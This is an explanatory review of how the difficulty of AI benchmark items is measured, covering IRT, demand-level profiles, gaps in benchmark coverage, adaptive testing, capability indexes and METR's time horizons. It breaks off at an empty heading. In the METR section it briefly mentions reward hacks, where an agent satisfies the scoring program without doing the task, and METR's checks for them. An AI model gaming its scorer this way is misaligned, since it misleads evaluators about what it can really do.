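The study tested an earlier generation of models and left out those that reason at length before answering or pass work to external tools. Most of its participants were not experts, so the expected failure rates for the science questions are high. The study shows that average accuracy can improve without eliminating failures on easy tasks, but it doesn't show how often current models fail on such tasks.

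### Do people and models find the same items hard?

Kordi and colleagues compared their failure-based difficulty scores with human-centred measures: school grade, the number of reasoning steps in a solution, the length of the question or answer, and expert ratings. Most rank correlations were close to zero. The strongest was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models.

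Zhang and colleagues report much closer agreement. They showed 20 people 70 pairs of questions, each pair from one subject, and asked which question was harder. The researchers' difficulty scores matched the group's consensus on 90% of the pairs. Simple failure counts matched it on 62.9%, and the Rasch formula matched it on 50%, the level expected by chance.

The comparison between methods is less convincing than it looks. When every model answers every question, the Rasch formula must rank the questions in the same order as the failure counts, so the gap of almost 13 points between the two can come only from ties or fitting errors. Individual judges also agreed with the new scores far less than the consensus did, ranging from 37% to 74% among the ten whose results appear in the published comparison.

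The three studies also differed in what they tested. Zhou and colleagues varied one feature of a task over a very wide range, up to sums with 100 digits, and almost any solver would do worse at the far end. Zhang and colleagues had people compare two questions directly. Kordi and colleagues mostly used stand-ins for human difficulty, such as school grade, on mixed tests with a narrower range. A school grade reflects when pupils usually learn something, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on textbooks for every grade at once to do worse on the later material. Human judgement therefore predicts a model's success fairly well within one kind of task but is a poor way to rank the assorted items on a test.

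### Training on easy or hard items

If difficulty were a single scale, a model that learned to solve hard items should also improve on easy ones. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Kordi and colleagues cite one in which training on easy data improved performance on hard tests almost as much as training on hard data, and another in which the hardest examples worked best.

To find out, they sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins by Rasch difficulty. They took seven open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained each further on a single bin. They then tested each model on the other nine bins and compared the results with its results before the extra training.

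Training helped most on difficulty bins close to the one the model had trained on. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on neighbouring bins but got worse from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest items made the same model worse at easy ones than it was without extra training. But training on one bin of ARC, a set of school science questions, made almost no difference to performance on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

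Some of these effects may have causes other than difficulty. The bins offer very little to learn from, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and only about 76 for MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. The hardest bins may also contain a larger share of items with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model fails those, and training on wrong answers would hurt performance at any level of difficulty. The experiment also trained models on a single band of difficulty, which developers of leading models don't do. It still shows that getting better at hard items doesn't necessarily make a model better at easy ones. Kordi and colleagues conclude that a high score on a test made only of very hard problems, such as Humanity's Last Exam, provides limited information about easier work.

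### Difficulty as a set of demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which replaces the single difficulty scale with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the item or something like it has appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Volume separates length from complexity, since ten simple sums in one item are harder to get entirely right than one sum but need no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

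Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three example items for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve an item at level l, which means almost everyone at level 1, one person in a hundred at level 3, and one in ten thousand at level 5. The rubric therefore includes human difficulty, but the designers estimated it rather than measured it. The levels don't always fit the rule. For example, on the scale for understanding other minds, the designers suggest level 4 for a classic puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Most five-year-olds can solve it, although the rule implies that only one person in a thousand could.

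To score an item, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads the rubric for one scale, reasons step by step and assigns a level. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated samples of 50 items per scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. However, if GPT-4o overlooks a trap in an item, it is likely to rate the item as easy, and other models may fail the item because they overlook the same trap.

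Evaluators then run a model on the items and draw a success curve for each scale. Hard items usually make several demands at once, so the curve for a scale includes an item at level l only if none of its other demands is above l. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in IRT, gives the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities form its profile.

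For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 items remained on the scale for knowledge of natural science. The model got 62% of them right and had an ability of 4.3. If a test designer repeated the 699 items at level 5 five hundred times, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. This is an improvement on a headline average. Ability also has an advantage over IRT because it is calculated only from the model's own results, so adding or removing other models would not change it.

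The profiles have two weaknesses. An item at level 4 for both knowledge and logic appears in both curves, so a drop at that level doesn't show which demand caused it. The method also assumes that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and gives this assumed point half the weight when fitting the curve. For a strong model that still solves most items at level 5, the estimated breakdown point lies beyond the data and depends heavily on this assumption.

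Profiles can suggest why a model failed, which a failure count or a human rating cannot. If an item demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, and its other demands are well within the model's abilities, that scale is the likely cause. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds.

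### How well demands predict success

An explanation of this kind is more useful if it also predicts results on new items. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a type of statistical predictor, to estimate the chance of success on an item from the item's 19 numbers. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average of the words' embeddings, which are numerical codes for words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller language model, with additional training for the task.

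The table gives two measures for each predictor, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The second, calibration error, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

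| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 demand levels predicted a model's success as well as a language model that had read the questions. They did increasingly better than the language model as the items became less familiar, which suggests that demand levels capture something more general than the wording of particular tests. A model's average accuracy would score 0.5 on the first measure in every row, because it assigns the same chance of success to every item. The results are strong evidence that demand levels help predict which tasks a model will fail, beyond what its average accuracy can show.

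Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which measure how well the predictions separate successes from failures, not the share of predictions that were correct. Those figures are for new items from familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

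Predictions for reasoning models deteriorated more. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to make such models fail, and the low calibration error supports that explanation. Another possible explanation is that reasoning models fail for reasons that none of the 18 scales covers.

### An easy question that most models fail

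*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking rather than driving to a car wash 50 metres away to have a car washed. Driving is the right answer because the car has to be there. Stating the distance shifts the answer towards a comparison of walking with driving and away from the purpose of the trip.

Wu and colleagues built 1,145 questions of this type, in which numbers and practical details distract from something that makes the task impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go ahead on 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 did so on 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the questions.

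So later models than those Zhou and colleagues tested still fail on some apparently easy items. These rates do not measure how common such failures are in everyday use, because the selection process kept questions that a strong model had already failed. More capable models generally did better, and the 12 tested do not include the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

The car wash question also shows how much difficulty can depend on the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question under six conditions, 20 times each. With the bare question, the model never gave the right answer. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it was right 85% of the time. Supplying facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised success to only 30%, while a prompt that combined everything reached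 100%. In a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 100 correct answers in 100 attempts with the structured instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product, success fell to between 0% and 30%. These experiments cover one question and two closely related models, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

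How difficult the question is depends on why someone is measuring its difficulty. Someone predicting how a similar model will respond to the bare question should treat it as very hard. Someone estimating the most a model can do, for example to judge what an attacker could get out of it, should treat it as easy, because the right instructions raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. A company whose customers will type the bare question should count every failure. These failures are worse because people find the question trivial, so customers have little reason to expect a mistake.

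A demand rubric would probably give the question low levels on most scales and wrongly predict success. Lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle, since Wu and colleagues found that models could often supply the missing common sense when asked without the distracting task. Models also did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a question rose, so adding a scale for misleading detail might correct the prediction. But if researchers add a scale whenever they find a new failure, the rubric becomes as circular as a failure count. The new scale would be justified only if it predicted failures on questions chosen without regard to whether models fail them.

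## Designing tests that cover the range of difficulty

Whichever definition of difficulty test designers use, they also have to decide how many items to write at each level, and those numbers act as weights. Sun and colleagues express this as a formula. If s(z) is a model's success rate at difficulty z, on a scale from 0 to 1, its score on a test of n items is

S = (1/n) · Σ s(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i and the sum runs over all the items. A level with 40 items counts ten times as much as a level with four, whether or not the designer intended it.

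### Reweighting a test

Suppose a test has 20 items at five levels of difficulty, most of them easy.

| Difficulty | Items | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 45% |
| Score on the test | 20 | 79.5% | 72% |
| Score if every level counts equally | | 60% | 64% |

E leads by 7.5 points on the test as written, but F leads by 4 points if every level counts equally.

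Sun and colleagues' bound on how far a comparison can mislead also rules out a reversal whenever the lead is larger than the bound. The distance between the two mixes, meaning how far items would have to move on average to turn one into the other, is 0.18, or 18% of the scale. E's lead changes fastest between 0.5 and 0.7, where it falls by 25 points over a fifth of the scale, or 125 points per unit. Multiplying this rate by the distance gives a bound of 22.5 points, so a lead of 7.5 points is too small to rule out a reversal. Calculating the rate requires both success curves, which are enough to compute the reweighted scores directly, so the bound is more useful as a warning than as a check.

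Sun and colleagues use a second theorem to justify spreading test items evenly across the difficulty scale by default. If an evaluator knows only that one model leads another by some average amount over the whole scale, an even spread is the only mix of difficulties guaranteed to show a lead of that size, wherever on the scale it arises.

Reweighting an existing test makes its score less precise. If every level in the example counts equally, the only item at the hardest level is worth a fifth of the score, so a lucky answer to it adds 20 points. The 20 reweighted items give a score about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones would.

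Another option is to drop items from crowded difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues did this with eight mathematics benchmarks, keeping the items closest to an even spread of difficulty. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while dropping items at random raised it only to 0.895. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The correlation didn't change for three of the eight benchmarks.

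### Gaps in coverage

A test may also have no items over part of the difficulty scale. Suppose a model improves substantially, but only within one band of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if the band is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, no statistical test can be guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance, however often the model repeats the items. This is because the whole band may lie between two items, leaving the distribution of the model's results unchanged. A wider band must contain at least one item, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

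This is a worst case because it allows a model to improve greatly at difficulty 0.45 and not at all at 0.40 or 0.50. Real improvements probably spread to neighbouring difficulties, where existing items would detect some of them.

To see how common such gaps are, Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the Rasch formula. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and up to 32 attempts per item. Eight benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. In nine, the five largest gaps together covered at least 30% of it.

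| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |

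Uneven spread and large gaps are largely separate problems. ScienceQA has thousands of items and only small gaps, but its spread of difficulty is the least even of the 25 tests. AIME24 is spread fairly evenly, but it has only 30 problems, so five gaps cover half the difficulty scale. Developers often use AIME24 to monitor training, where gaps matter most.

The survey has two weaknesses. Sun and colleagues set each benchmark's easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1, so a test made entirely of easy items could have an even spread and no gaps. Their measures therefore can't show that a test lacks hard items. Some gaps may also come from coarse estimates. Twelve models attempted each HumanEval problem four times, so a problem's total successes must be a whole number from 0 to 48, and the Rasch formula gives problems with equal totals the same difficulty. Small gaps would appear even if the problems'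 true difficulties had none.

### Writing items to fill the gaps

Sun and colleagues also developed BenchFill, a method for filling gaps. It gives a language model the four existing items closest in difficulty to the midpoint of a gap, and the model rewrites each item in four ways. A second model checks the answers, and the original 12 models attempt the valid versions to place them on the existing difficulty scale. The versions closest to the midpoint join the pool for the next round, and the process runs for up to eight rounds. Human experts review the final choice. In one case, a chess problem with six black rooks on an 8 × 8 board became one with seven on a 9 × 9 board, and its difficulty rose from 0.864 to 0.886.

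Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by an average of 33%. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%. Rewriting randomly chosen items, with the same number of attempts, reduced it by 18%.

To check whether the new items help detect progress, the researchers gave three models extra training designed to improve them around a gap, using a different year of the AIME competition for each. None of the three improved by a statistically significant amount on the original 30 problems, but all three did with one BenchFill problem added. Llama-3.1-8B's gain rose from 0.2 to 3.4 points.

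Almost all of that gain comes from the added problem. Llama attempted each of the 31 problems 32 times before training and 32 times after, so a gain of 3.4 points means 34 more successes. Two of those were on the original problems. The other 32 were on the added problem, which Llama never solved before training and always solved afterward. This confirms that a test can miss a narrow improvement, but the researchers created that improvement deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

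### Choosing items for each model

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of solving it, so the many items in a fixed test that are too easy or too hard for a given model add little. Adaptive testing, long used in education, chooses each item based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, needs a bank of items with known difficulty and discrimination (how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones). It selects the most informative item for the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats until it reaches a set number of items.

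Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1 and the prior on ability is standard normal, so the ability estimate starts at 0. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model solves it, the estimate rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.40. If the model fails that one, the estimate falls to 0.07.

Hofmann and colleagues built their item bank from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. They judged each method by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill, and by how much the results jumped from one point in training to the next. Each row of the table compares Fluid Benchmarking with a different earlier method that uses the same number of items. Lower numbers are better.

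| Items per benchmark | Error in predicted rank, earlier method | Error in predicted rank, Fluid | Variation during training, earlier method | Variation during training, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| 1,848 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 20.4 | 4.8 |

Fluid Benchmarking predicted ranks only slightly better than the best earlier method, but its results were much steadier. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to item response theory (IRT) and the steadiness to adaptive selection. On MMLU, the method beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many items.

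These savings apply to estimating a single ability. Adaptive testing concentrates on items that the model solves about half the time, so it measures the middle of the success curve and relies on the IRT formula for the ends. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails fewer than 1% of easy tasks, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row. An adaptive test would skip nearly all of those tasks, as well as the very hard tasks on which a rare success could be dangerous. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests, where rare failures often matter most. An evaluator who uses it for safety should add a fixed set of items at whichever end of the curve is relevant.

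### Choosing a shorter test for every model

Designers can also use item information to build one short test for all models. Zhou and colleagues did this in *Lost in Benchmarks?* with PSN-IRT, their neural-network version of the four-parameter formula. They fitted it to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and selected the 1,000 most informative items. They compared the model rankings from these items with rankings based on people's preferences between models' answers.

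Among seven strong models, the short test's ranking agreed with people's ranking at 0.90 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For the full set of 41,871 items, agreement was only 0.24. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, the short test put 20 in the same order as people did, and the full set put 13. When weaker models were included, the short test's advantage almost disappeared, with agreement of 0.69 against 0.64 for the full set.

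Choosing the 1,000 most discriminating items worked much worse. The strong models scored almost identically on them, because those items mainly separated weak models from strong ones. An item's discrimination is useful only for models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

The result for strong models is promising, but it comes from seven models whose answers helped select the items. Twelve results per item are also very few for estimating four parameters. A fairer trial would choose the items with one set of models and use them to rank a different set.

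Information can also show where a difficult test is imprecise. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed 29 models' answers to text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The test was most precise slightly below the middle of the ability scale and much less precise for the strongest models. But they had to leave out 85 of the 513 questions because no model answered them correctly, and those questions may be the ones that separate stronger models later. The models' average accuracy on the remaining questions was 17%, about what guessing among six options would give. The formula didn't account for guessing, so some of the estimated difficulties may reflect luck.

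### Predicting difficulty from the text

All these methods need difficulty estimates, which normally means running many models on every new item. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reduced this work by predicting difficulty from a question's wording. They trained a simple linear predictor using 172 models' results on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. The predictor's input is a language model's numerical representation of the question's text. On held-out data, the predicted difficulties accounted for models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

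This may not work on unfamiliar kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues gave their network the text of each item instead of an identifier, and its accuracy in predicting answers fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They argue that questions with similar wording don't necessarily behave alike as test items. In the ADeLe experiments, a predictor based on word embeddings did no better than chance on new benchmarks.

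Truong and colleagues also found that adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,236 questions in the bank, 31 questions were enough. With a much smaller bank, 31 weren't enough, because the test ran short of questions at the right difficulty. The test-takers were simulations that followed the Rasch formula exactly, so savings with real models could be smaller.

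To enlarge the bank, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. The predictor's difficulty estimates for these questions differed from the requested difficulty by an average of 0.15 on the ability scale, but training had rewarded the model for making the two match. A second check used real answers from eight models held out of the fit. Their abilities measured with the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with their abilities measured with the original questions. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. BenchFill runs models on each new question, which takes more compute but measures difficulty directly.

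### Joining tests on one scale

No single test covers the whole range from early language models to current ones. Researchers can put several tests on one scale if some models have taken more than one. Suppose model Q scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one. If both tests have a slope of 1, Q is two units above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is three units harder. A model that scores 50% on the new test is therefore three units more capable than one that scores 50% on the old test, even if the two models have taken no test in common. If Q's developer had trained it specifically for the new test, the three-unit gap would be wrong, and so would every comparison that depends on it.

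*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this by applying the two-parameter IRT formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model's capability replaces its ability in the formula, and a benchmark's slope replaces an item's discrimination. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65.

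The estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest tests. If every model scores about 2% on a test, its difficulty may be 3.9 units above the models' ability with a slope of 1, or 1.9 units above with a slope of 2. The researchers think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. Scores from outside sources add uncertainty because different evaluators often gave models different tools and prompts.

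The research group Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting, so a difference of 20 points equals the gap between these two models. Epoch AI also plots the expected score on each benchmark against the index. A benchmark with a steep curve will soon saturate, while one with a shallow curve can separate models over a wider range.

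### What a single index loses

In the *Rosetta Stone* data, some models do better or worse in particular fields than their single capability number predicts. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

Whether to use one ability estimate per model or a separate one for each dataset depends on the purpose. Truong and colleagues predicted held-out answers both ways. The probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.83 with a single estimate and 0.87 with separate ones. A single estimate therefore keeps most of the information needed for broad comparisons, but separate estimates would still help someone choosing a model for one kind of work.

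An index built from benchmark averages also hides which items each model failed within a benchmark. Models A and B, which both scored 70% but failed on different items, would have the same score for that benchmark in the index. Adding more tests to the index cannot recover that difference. Readers would need results on individual items, or at least separate averages for easy and hard ones.

### Is designed difficulty real?

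To cover the whole range, a designer has to set each task's difficulty before any model has taken the test. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks how well this works on 2,910 short tasks in which an AI agent operates one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. A language model wrote the task specifications, assigned each task to one of four difficulty tiers and rated it on seven kinds of demand. A person then completed every task, taking 4.8 seconds on average.

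Guan and colleagues tested six models with several interfaces. The accessibility tree interface gives an agent a screenshot and a text description of the page's controls. The pixel interface provides only the screenshot, and the agent has to click on coordinates.

| Designed tier | Accessibility tree | Pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (easy) | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| L1 (medium) | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| L2 (hard) | 77.4% | 57.6% |
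| L3 (hardest) | 71.4% | 49.5% |

Success falls from each tier to the next, so the tiers track difficulty on average, but they are much less reliable for individual tasks. Of the seven demands, the need for precise control correlated most strongly with failure (0.44), accounting for about a fifth of the variation in failure rates. The difficulty of reaching the target came next (0.31). The need to tell similar controls apart correlated at only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. A designer who made tasks harder mainly by adding similar-looking controls would have produced a test with a much narrower range of difficulty than intended.

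The interface can affect completion rates more than the difficulty tier does. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of all tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixels, a larger drop than from the easiest to the hardest tier with either interface. A difficulty rating for these tasks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the interface.

Human effort was also a poor guide to how hard some tasks were for agents. Nine types of component took a person two steps or fewer, but agents succeeded less than 60% of the time. Agents resized table columns correctly in 24% of attempts and set a range slider correctly in 40%. They usually found the right slider but couldn't move it to the right value.

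Guan and colleagues used these results to create a harder set of 912 new tasks. With pixels only, Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.4 mini by 8 points on the original benchmark (85.4% against 77.1%) and by 23 points on the new one (60.9% against 37.7%). Both scores fell partly because the new tasks concentrate on interactions that were difficult for these models. Claude Opus 4.6, whose failures were not used to select the tasks, scored 65.4%, so the set is also hard for a model it was not designed around.

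## Breakdown points along task length

Human effort was a poor guide to difficulty on ComponentBench, where a typical task took a person about five seconds. It is a much better guide across tasks that range from seconds to days. METR, a research non-profit, uses it to express a model's breakdown point in minutes and hours. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a fitted curve predicts a given success rate. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, the curve predicts a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

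A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Combining separate short tasks also doesn't make a longer one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

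### From raw runs to a published number

The task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using the ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The people it hires know nothing about the project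 beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone who already knew the code would be faster.

Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main suite. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and rescores the runs that contain them.

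The next step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, METR's formula for the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula of item response theory (IRT), with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but with two changes. The difficulty comes from human timings instead of from the models' results, and the slope belongs to the model instead of the item.

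METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most likely. Some tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To calculate error bars, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve to each sample.

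Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### One horizon, two slopes

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other 1.2. Each time task length doubles, the first model's odds of success fall by about a third and the second's by more than half.

| Success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 1.2 |
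|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.4 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 20 hours | 6.3 hours |

The steeper model resembles model A from the first section, and the shallower one resembles model B. A firm that needs a model to succeed four times in five can give the steeper model tasks three times as long as the shallower one. Someone who can try repeatedly and needs only one success gets more from the shallower model, which still solves a fifth of the tasks that take a person 20 hours.

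The 99% row is the least reliable. If the first model's slope were 0.7 instead of 0.6, its 80% horizon would rise from 12 minutes to 17, but its 99% horizon would triple, from 3.4 seconds to 10. An error of that size in the slope is easy to make. The row also depends on the logistic curve keeping its shape up to near-certain success, where a suite of this size has few failures to check it against.

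In a post on the limits of the method, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score no higher than 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons because those two trends are so alike. The similarity is weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted slope can become shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though it does no worse on short tasks.

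### What METR found when it varied the fit

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a research note that month, METR examined how much its other choices mattered. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours.

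In one test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

An occasional failure on a one-minute task can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so the likelihood heavily penalizes any failure there. The penalty for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is ten times the penalty for failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. The fit can reduce this penalty only by flattening the curve, which lowers predicted success on short tasks and raises it on long ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so few results constrain the curve at the long end. As a result, the 80%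 horizon comes out too low and the 50% horizon too high. METR found a large effect on the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

METR then tried other curves. One capped success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail about one trivial task in every 100 or 200. Others had thicker tails, gave less weight to extreme predictions, or followed the local average of the results. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. For recent models, most of the alternatives gave shorter 50% horizons than the standard curve, and many gave longer 80% horizons.

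The choice of tasks affects the horizon more than the choice of curve does. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the drop came from excluding its high scores on the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR treats the scores as legitimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the estimates from the alternative curves mostly fall well inside it.

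To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best on both measures of error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) repeated the comparison on 26 models, and the single slope beat separate slopes on 11 of its 12 measures.

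If all models share a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. Their curves never cross, as under the Rasch formula, so the models rank in the same order at every success rate. Real models may have different slopes, but with about 230 tasks, each model's estimated slope is so noisy that using it makes predictions worse. A buyer who compares two models' published 50% and 80% horizons to see which is steadier is therefore mostly comparing noise. Detecting a difference like the one between models A and B would take many more tasks at the short and long ends, where their curves separate.

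### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

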